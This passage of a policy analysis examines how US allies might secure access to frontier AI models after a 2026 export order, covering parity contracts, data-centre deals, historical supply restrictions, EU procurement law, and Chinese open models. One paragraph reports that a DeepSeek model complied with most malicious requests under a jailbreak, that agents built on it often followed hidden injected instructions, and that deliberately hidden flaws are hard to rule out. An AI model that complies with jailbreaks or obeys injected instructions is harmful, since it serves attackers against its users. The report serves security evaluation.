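Leicht called the Fable 5 shutdown a "red herring" for the question of parity. No market had Fable 5 during the shutdown, so Britain had no less access than the United States. The shutdown would not have breached a parity contract, so such a contract would not have helped Britain.

That accurately describes what customers experienced, but the order itself named only foreign nationals, as Anthropic reported that day. Americans lost access only because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart. A company that could reliably check nationality could have obeyed the order and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, and allies would have faced the gap that parity is supposed to prevent.

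The order also weakens one of Leicht's arguments, because in June the government tried to allow a model on the American market while barring allies from it for security reasons. Leicht expects the government not to do this because, he argues, a model safe enough for every American company can't be very dangerous.

Equal treatment ended in practice on 26 June, at least for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter that lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees". A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model, while a French hospital that Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing could not. This broke parity for restricted models, which Leicht's commercial contract would not have covered. Fable 5, by contrast, came back in every country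 at once.

An ally negotiating a parity clause should therefore define it by both what the company is allowed to sell and what it actually sells. The ally could require the company to seek an exemption immediately if an order treated the ally's customers differently. If the exemption didn't come within, say, 30 days, the company would have to pay compensation or release the ally's data-centre capacity to a competitor. The company might refuse to bear the cost of a decision it didn't make, but it would lobby harder if it had more to lose.

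### What the existing deals contain

No deal described here contains a parity guarantee. Stargate Norway looked like a possible start. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a site near Narvik with 230 megawatts of power, perhaps 290 more later, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Even the enlarged site would have had only about half the power of the one-gigawatt site Leicht has in mind, which would hold more than 400,000 chips at the same ratio of chips to power.

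OpenAI was to be an early customer for the computing power. The builders, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker, promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority in using the chips. That promise gave them somewhere to run models but no right to use OpenAI's newest ones. The nearest thing to such a right was Nscale's expectation that it and Aker, as OpenAI customers, would get "local access to models and AI services".

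OpenAI never signed for the capacity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April to rent 30,000 more chips at the site. OpenAI decided to lease computing power there through Microsoft because it was cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for a British site and that Google took over an Nscale data centre in London.

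Norway still gets its data centre. But Leicht's argument depends on the company having a lot to lose if access stopped, and OpenAI had not committed to the site. An ally that wants a developer as its advocate should get a signed contract, and preferably the developer's own money, before it grants the land and electricity.

Australia's agreement with Anthropic is vaguer. In the memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, Anthropic intends to "take steps towards" giving local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure. The two sides will also exchange technical information on safety and forecast what data centres the region will need. The memorandum has no legal effect and includes no promise about new models. Australians lost access to Fable 5 ten weeks later, along with everyone else.

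The Gulf states built on a larger scale but were in a weaker position to ask for parity. Leicht thinks the UAE had enough trouble persuading Washington to let it have the chips. His proposal also came too late for most of these negotiations, because before 2026 few governments worried about losing access to models. He expects future deals to include parity, but nobody has yet been able to test that forecast.

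### How food and tax rules held up a technology deal

Britain has already seen an agreement between governments become tied to other disputes. In September 2025, it signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States during President Trump's state visit. The two governments planned to work together on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. They also planned to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and to connect their AI testing institutes more closely. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

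The terms in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* were weak. The technology deal was not legally binding, and it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal from May 2025, which was not binding either (White House, 2025). Neither government had to spend any money, and either could leave by giving notice, normally 180 days if they couldn't agree on a date. The technology deal did not guarantee Britain access to a model.

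Three months later the United States suspended the technology deal with Britain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). American officials objected to Britain's digital services tax and its rules on food and online safety, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). British ministers insisted that they would not bargain away the tax or their digital rules.

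The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain, so it falls heavily on American firms. The tax is unrelated to AI safety or to keeping chips from China, but the United States could still easily connect it to the technology deal because Britain had agreed to make one depend on the other.

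Talks restarted in February 2026, but the disputes continued. The United States threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes and said in August that the threat was "not a bluff", according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. The new British government, under Andy Burnham, said it was willing to discuss its digital services tax. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, found in late October that the deal had only partly revived and that companies had abandoned some of the promised investment.

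The tariff threat probably moved Britain more than the suspended deal did, since a 100% tariff would cost it far more than delayed research projects. The case still partly supports Leicht's preference for contracts with companies. Such a contract would have kept food standards out of the negotiations, but OpenAI also dropped its British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. An ally could ask Washington for a clause listing the only grounds for suspension, such as a security breach or the diversion of chips. If Washington refused, the ally would at least know that the deal might be suspended for other reasons.

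### Aligning, specialising and hedging

A longer study by Chatham House sets out four strategies for countries that can't build a complete AI industry of their own.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands | A foreign takeover or a new technology ends its advantage |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for guaranteed access | UAE | The superpower's priorities change |
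| Share | Buys and builds together with other countries | EU members | The members disagree |
| Hedge | Combines several suppliers with some capacity of its own | Japan | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier |

Most American allies already combine these strategies, so the advice is useful mainly for making each one less risky. Chatham House recommends that countries that align put in writing what access they will get and the conditions under which either side may suspend it. They should bargain with their energy, location or market when they commit, because they will have less to offer afterwards. They should also employ enough specialists to test foreign models and manage a change of supplier.

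A country that specialises has to keep what it has built. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss, though many people at the time saw it as a compliment to British AI. Chatham House advises governments to give themselves the power to block such sales.

A government can start hedging through its public contracts by refusing to buy systems that lock its data into one company's format. It can also arrange a substitute and set aside the money for it in advance. This costs more in normal times and takes skilled staff, so Chatham House thinks it suits countries like Japan and Singapore better than poorer or more threatened ones.

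Brookings favours what it calls modular sovereignty, in which countries keep some control over the layers that matter most to them and accept dependence in the others. They would also use their power as customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, compared with up to €10 billion of public money in the EU's latest programme for large AI data centres. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed part of their spending together, they could insist on the right to move their data and switch suppliers.

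The sharpest disagreement is over bottlenecks such as Dutch lithography machines. Chatham House wants countries to trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Brookings warns against treating them as leverage at all, because that would invite the confrontation allies hope to avoid. It would rather both sides recognize how much they need each other and show restraint.

Stanford adds that a country should be cautious because it may be able to use its leverage, or even threaten to use it, only once before the other side starts looking for a different supplier. Britain similarly lost the leverage its uranium stockpile gave it, though in that case because the ore ran out. ASML's machines would take far longer to replace, so a Dutch threat could be effective for years. But it would also give the United States a strong reason to pay for a substitute, and the Netherlands could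 not take the threat back.

Restraint alone is also risky for the Netherlands, since Congress is considering the MATCH Act even though the Dutch have made no such threat. Offering supply as part of a deal seems better than threatening to cut it off or leaving it out of the discussion. The Dutch could commit to long-term supply and maintenance in return for an equally long commitment on AI access, and each side could suspend its part if the other did. American chipmakers would have more certainty than they do now, so they would be less likely to look for another supplier than if the Dutch issued an ultimatum.

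Stanford considers a similar bargain for other countries, in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. It sees the best chances with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It also finds that many governments don't regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and that without trust, American assurances count for less than mutual leverage. An ally with little to withhold should therefore pay only for access it can use now and spend some of what it saves on a backup.

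## When partners build their own systems or turn to a rival

An ally that doubts American promises may buy a backup AI system and later come to prefer it. If enough allies do this, the alliance fragments into groups with separate AI systems, suppliers or rules that no longer work together.

| Form of fragmentation | Example | Cost to the leading state | Cost to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate suppliers | France pays for a model that does the same work as an American one | Lost sales, and less leverage from threatening a cut-off | A second development bill, perhaps for a worse model |
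| Incompatible rules | A cloud service that passes American security tests fails European ones | Its companies must run separate versions, and allied agencies struggle to share systems | Fewer products, which arrive later |
| Movement to a rival's technology | A ministry builds its services on a Chinese model | Lost sales and influence, and perhaps less help with export controls | A new dependence, extra security checks and suspicion in Washington |

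Incompatible rules can do harm even when every government wants the same thing. Suppose three allies each require six weeks of safety tests. If they accept one another's results, a developer can enter all three markets after six weeks. If each ally requires its own tests and they run one after another, the last ally waits 18 weeks, and by then the developer may be about to release its next model.

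A second supplier can strengthen an alliance if it keeps working when the first one fails. If each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail that year is 0.25%. But if both need the same American licence, the chance that both fail is close to 5%, and the ally has paid for a second supplier without getting a backup. The two systems also have to work together, and the second must be as hard to steal from as the first.

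When an ally has a good backup AI system, the United States loses some leverage over it but gains a partner whose hospitals and armed forces can keep working if an attack disables an American provider. Whether the United States should welcome the backup therefore depends on how much it values being able to threaten that ally.

### Whether unreliable supply creates competitors

At the June G7 summit, President Macron urged the United States to share its best models and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to Newsday (2026). The United States has restricted supplies of strategic technology to its allies before, and in three cases later lost much of the market.

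**Uranium enrichment.** In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission enriched nearly all the uranium for power stations outside the communist countries. In July 1974 it stopped signing new contracts because existing orders had taken up all its plants' capacity. It also told some foreign customers, who were already building reactors that would need the fuel, that their signed contracts were now conditional.

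But Europe had started on its own plants before the halt, so the halt can't have caused them, though it did bring them customers. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment by centrifuge and set up a joint company, Urenco, the following year. France founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in November 1973. By then the Commission had begun to demand earlier and firmer orders, and the Arab oil embargo had just raised fears about energy, so worries about supply probably played some part in Eurodif.

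Eurodif's plant in southern France began production in 1979. By the mid-1980s, the American share of the non-communist market had fallen to roughly half, partly because American prices were high.

The alliance eventually benefited from its partners' enrichment programs. When Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, Russia was supplying about a quarter of what American reactors used. The main alternatives were Urenco, which by then owned a large enrichment plant in New Mexico, and Orano, the French company that had taken over Eurodif's business.

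In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European governments had been developing since the early 1960s. Europa kept failing, so the two countries turned to the United States. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, on condition that France and West Germany used them only for experiments and didn't compete with Intelsat, the international satellite consortium that the United States then dominated.

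European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, before either launch. They already knew that the United States might refuse to launch satellites that could hurt Intelsat, and France used this as an argument for Ariane. The restriction helped keep a European rocket programme alive after Europa's failure, but European governments had already wanted their own rocket for at least ten years.

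Ariane first flew in December 1979 and was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites by the late 1980s. American mistakes helped it. The United States had moved its commercial satellites to the space shuttle and let production of its older rockets run down, then stopped carrying commercial satellites on the shuttle after Challenger exploded in 1986.

In March 1999 the United States began regulating exports of commercial satellites and their components as weapons. Congress had ordered the change after finding that American companies had helped China understand why its rockets were failing. A European manufacturer now needed the State Department's permission to launch a satellite from China if it contained even one controlled American part.

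The company now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them between 2005 and 2012. The Economist reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen to 50%, from 83% before the change.

This is the clearest case of the three, because Thales Alenia designed the satellites to avoid the rule. Still, the company's predecessors had been building satellites since Symphonie, and the collapse of the technology boom in 2000 had disrupted the whole market. The satellites were also less independent than advertised. In 2013 an American supplier admitted that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences. Some of those parts had ended up in the satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped selling the line. The United States moved most commercial satellites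 back to lighter controls the following year.

| Restriction | When the rival began | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new enrichment contracts, July 1974 | Urenco 1970–71, Eurodif 1973 | Nearly all of the non-communist market | Roughly half by the mid-1980s |
| Conditions on launching Symphonie, 1974 | Europa in the early 1960s, Ariane in 1973 | Nearly all launches for foreign customers | Ariane had about half of commercial launches by the late 1980s |
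| Weapons rules for satellites, March 1999 | European makers decades earlier, the new design afterwards | 83% of commercial manufacturing | 50% by 2008 |

Restrictions seem to help existing competitors much more than they create new ones. An American cut-off would therefore do more for a company like France's Mistral, which already has models to sell, than for a country starting from nothing. Even the European projects that were already under way took five or six years to deliver, which is longer than an ally could comfortably wait for a replacement AI model.

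### What allies have done so far

Several allied projects that people now describe as a response to the June export order against Anthropic began before it. The EU published its plan nine days before the order. In May, German newspapers reported the rejection of an American intelligence supplier, and Canada launched its AI strategy on 4 June. The order increased political support for these projects, much as the 1974 enrichment halt brought customers to Urenco.

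**The European Union.** In 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, and announced strategies for open-source software and energy (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act would use government purchasing to reduce the EU's reliance on foreign providers. The Commission reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

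*The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains the four levels of assurance the act would create for cloud services. Nearly every provider that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1, which includes keeping customers' data in the EU. Level 2 would also require staff to be in the EU and foreign-owned providers to have safeguards against their home countries' sanctions and trade controls. Level 3 would require European ownership and control, and level 4 would add control over the software itself.

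Level 3 has an exception for companies from approved countries. A country qualifies only if it has no power to make cloud providers disrupt their service and keeps its own market open to European providers. The United States would have trouble meeting the first condition because it forced Anthropic to switch off two models in an evening.

When public authorities compare bids for cloud and AI services, they would also have to give some credit for European research, technology or hardware. The explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. That could help a European company beat a somewhat better American bid, but not a much better one. For example, if an American company earned 100 of the other 105 points and none for European content, a European company with the full 15 points would need more than 85 of the other points to win.

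Most of the large sums in the package are targets for investment that the EU hopes to attract, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). They include €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and AI gigafactories (very large data centres). The EU would put in some public money and try to get private investors to supply the rest, mainly through a fund in its 2028–2034 budget. Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years, or less than €300 million a year. Europe spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary software and IT services, according to the Commission's own strategy.

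The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still lists the act as a proposal and notes that the companies and groups that consider it discriminatory are mostly non-European. Members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technology, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). But Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the draft would probably leave government purchasing much as it is, partly because the stricter levels apply only to services that help preserve public order.

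Europe's record also gives reason for doubt. Chatham House calls Gaia-X, an earlier attempt at a European cloud, "troubled", and the EU has already scaled down its plans for gigafactories.

The best-known cases of a European government dropping an American supplier involve Palantir, whose software searches and connects large collections of data. In May, German media reported that the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, had chosen a product from the French company ChapsVision instead. heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* cites reports that the agency meant the purchase as a signal against dependence on American technology. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) reports that the interior ministry would not confirm the purchase and said it had no "focus on a particular manufacturer".

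France was more open about it. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would replace Palantir with ChapsVision's ArgonOS. The agency had renewed Palantir's contract for three years only six months earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*). France may therefore be paying for both systems for some time.

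These purchases could strengthen the alliance, since two neighbouring agencies with the same software should find it easier to work together. They are a less useful guide to frontier AI. ChapsVision could replace Palantir because it already had a competing product, but no European company has a model that competes with the best American ones.

**Canada.** Prime Minister Mark Carney warned in June that foreign AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). Canada has given up on a single comprehensive AI law. It wants narrower laws, control over some of its own computing and models, and a different coalition for each issue, as its UN ambassador, David Lametti, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

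Germany is Canada's closest partner so far. Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both language model developers, have agreed to merge. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, showed off the alliance at a conference in September, according to Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026). He then went to Berlin for talks on AI sovereignty and cooperation with Europe (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). The visit produced no new funding terms or deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026).

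So far, allies have changed a few contracts and made many plans, and they could still change course easily. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that European governments and critical infrastructure don't yet rely on American AI models as heavily as they do on American cloud services, so this is a good time for Europe to find other suppliers and for the United States to offer better terms.

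### The Oxford blueprint

Some researchers think allies should build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., November 2025) proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too few resources to reach the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford.

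They argue that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese models gives the supplier power over it. A country that avoids them may fall behind in science, industry and defence. The memo compares four ways out:

| Strategy | Would it reach the frontier? | Would it protect sovereignty? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Close, but some months behind and open to restriction | No | Low at first, then continuing payments |
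| Use open models | No, they trail by months | Partly | Low |
| Support a national champion | No | Partly | High for each country |
| Build a model with other countries | Yes, if members pool enough | Yes, through shared control | High, but shared |

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can train one model together for far less than they would spend training ten. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

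The partnership would have a few main research centres. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff in return for rights to use the models. Appointed managers would make most decisions, so that governments wouldn't have to agree on every detail. According to the memo, a commitment to safety could also attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership might recruit from this group, but some of them already have very well-paid jobs in California.

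The memo estimated the cost of the leading training run at $480 million in 2025. If that cost kept multiplying by 2.4 each year, it would reach $6.6 billion in 2028 (0.48 × 2.4³). The leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion by then. A leading laboratory needs several such runs and clusters, as well as years of experiments.

Computing power is the largest gap. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. The memo counted on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU has since reduced its plans. The chips would mostly be American, so the United States could block the project by refusing to export them.

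Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because members would still gain data centres, skilled people and better public services. Anton Leicht, who proposed trading data centres for access, disagrees.

### A $500 billion alternative

In June, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated what it would take for allies to build a frontier model of their own. The answer was about $500 billion over four years. Leicht admits that the figures are educated guesses, but they add up to roughly that:

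| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to regions, industries and voters who might oppose the project | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they would give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
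| Electricity and power grids | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

This comes to about $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, and Meta's models still trail the best. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion combined this year. A rich coalition could afford the project, but it would be competing with leaders that spend much more.

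Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea might join later, but for now their relations with Washington are good enough that they would prefer their own deals. Members would commit most of their money at the start and lose it if they left, so that the United States couldn't easily tempt them away one by one. A company modeled on a private firm would do the research, and a senior official from each country would handle relations with its government. Governments would own most of the company and could sell shares if it succeeded.

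The project would need American chips just when it threatened American companies. Leicht proposes that the coalition deter Washington from blocking the sales by threatening to withhold lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a reason to lobby for the project. But the allies would be using their best bargaining tool just to keep buying chips, and would have little left to bargain with for American models.

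In a Substack reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that allies first pool the bottlenecks they control and use them to demand access to American models. If that failed, the coalition could build its own model. Starting with the bottlenecks would be much cheaper. But guywj acknowledges that ASML has so far brought the Netherlands more American pressure than leverage, and that Washington could break up this coalition just as it could Leicht's.

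Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share of such a speculative project, and he thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. He still prefers deals with American companies, and would change his mind only if those deals failed and governments showed they were willing to pay.

### The case against a cheaper model

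A more affordable option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that a large public project of this kind makes little sense, whatever the United States does. If the United States keeps selling its best models, allies can import them and save money. If it keeps those models for itself and they give their owners a decisive advantage, a model that is months behind won't protect allies.

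Following the leading developers could also become harder. Today a developer can study the leading models by using them, and can train its own model on their answers. It could do neither if only the American government and a few companies had access to those models. The leaders would also have better AI agents doing their research, so the gap might grow.

Tom Reed, the interviewer, suggested presenting the follower to Washington as a democratic alternative to Chinese open models. Leicht replied that the United States would dislike any project that gave away a model nearly as good as its best within four months. American companies would lose sales, and American defenders would have only four months to prepare before criminals had the same abilities. But Chinese developers already put this kind of pressure on the United States, so an allied model might not add much.

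Leicht's argument is strongest if access is either permanently open or permanently closed. The June order cut off access only for a short time, and a model six months behind the frontier would be a useful fallback in a case like that. Leicht accepts this more limited use, and *Import Imperatives* recommends combining several import deals with some home-grown models below the frontier.

At the G7 summit, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told leaders that democracies should produce both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable, a more ambitious goal than having a fallback. His company has a commercial interest in that goal.

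### China's offer

Allies already have a free fallback in Chinese models, because companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of them. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a downloaded copy, a guarantee the United States cannot give for hosted access.

Many developers have accepted the offer. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a downloaded model may run a whole company or never be opened. A study by OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, instead measured how much text models processed. It found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly traffic over the year to November 2025, and almost 30% in some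 weeks.

Governments also use Chinese models. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. Singapore is also a founding member of Pax Silica, so a country can evidently adopt a rival's technology for one purpose and remain in the American camp.

The security risks depend on how an ally uses a Chinese model. If it uses DeepSeek's own app, its data goes to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. Italy blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted it on government devices. An ally that runs the weights on its own computers avoids sending data to China, but the model may still be unsafe. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly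 malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so it has an interest in unflattering results for Chinese models. But anyone can download the models, so other laboratories can check the results. Ruling out a flaw that a developer has deliberately hidden is much harder, and an ally would be unwise to rely on a few tests before letting a Chinese model run its power grid.

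China could also stop publishing its best models. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest to itself. Allies would keep the copies they had, but these would soon become outdated.

China also offers a political alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, saying that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation, which China launched a year later, is meant to help countries share technology and agree on rules. It appeals most to poorer countries left out of American partnerships. A rich ally that joined would gain little that it couldn't already download, and could lose American goodwill.

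### Signs to watch

An American official who wants to know whether allies are drifting away can compare a few measurements with their position in late 2026:

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | A change worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | The EU's proposed credit for European content is at most 15 points in 120 | Lawmakers raise it, or require European ownership for ordinary public services |
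| Market share of new suppliers | European companies had about 15% of the EU cloud market in 2022 | Their share rises for several years, especially in defence and healthcare |
| Use of Chinese models | Common among software developers | Allied ministries or power companies adopt them for important work |
| Export-control requests | The Netherlands opposes the MATCH Act but keeps its own controls on chip equipment | An ally refuses a request that it would once have accepted, or relaxes existing controls |

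As a partner moves toward its own AI systems or a rival's, its procurement rules are likely to change first, because the government can rewrite them before any local supplier is ready. Market share changes more slowly. An official who had waited for the European uranium enrichment companies Urenco and Eurodif to win customers would have noticed them years after their governments had committed the money. Signed contracts and budget votes are better evidence of a partner's intentions than ministers' speeches, and orders for chips are better still.

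No single sign proves that an ally is leaving the partnership. If Germany buys French intelligence software but still matches American export controls, it has added a supplier without reducing its cooperation. American officials would have more reason to worry if Germany also began refusing requests to limit exports of chipmaking equipment.

U.S. officials should record why an ally refuses, because the reason suggests what might change its mind. An ally that complains about lost sales may accept a larger payment. One that has found a good alternative supplier will want something that supplier can't provide. But if an ally says it no longer believes American promises, a larger promise will do little good, and Washington would do better to deliver something before asking again.
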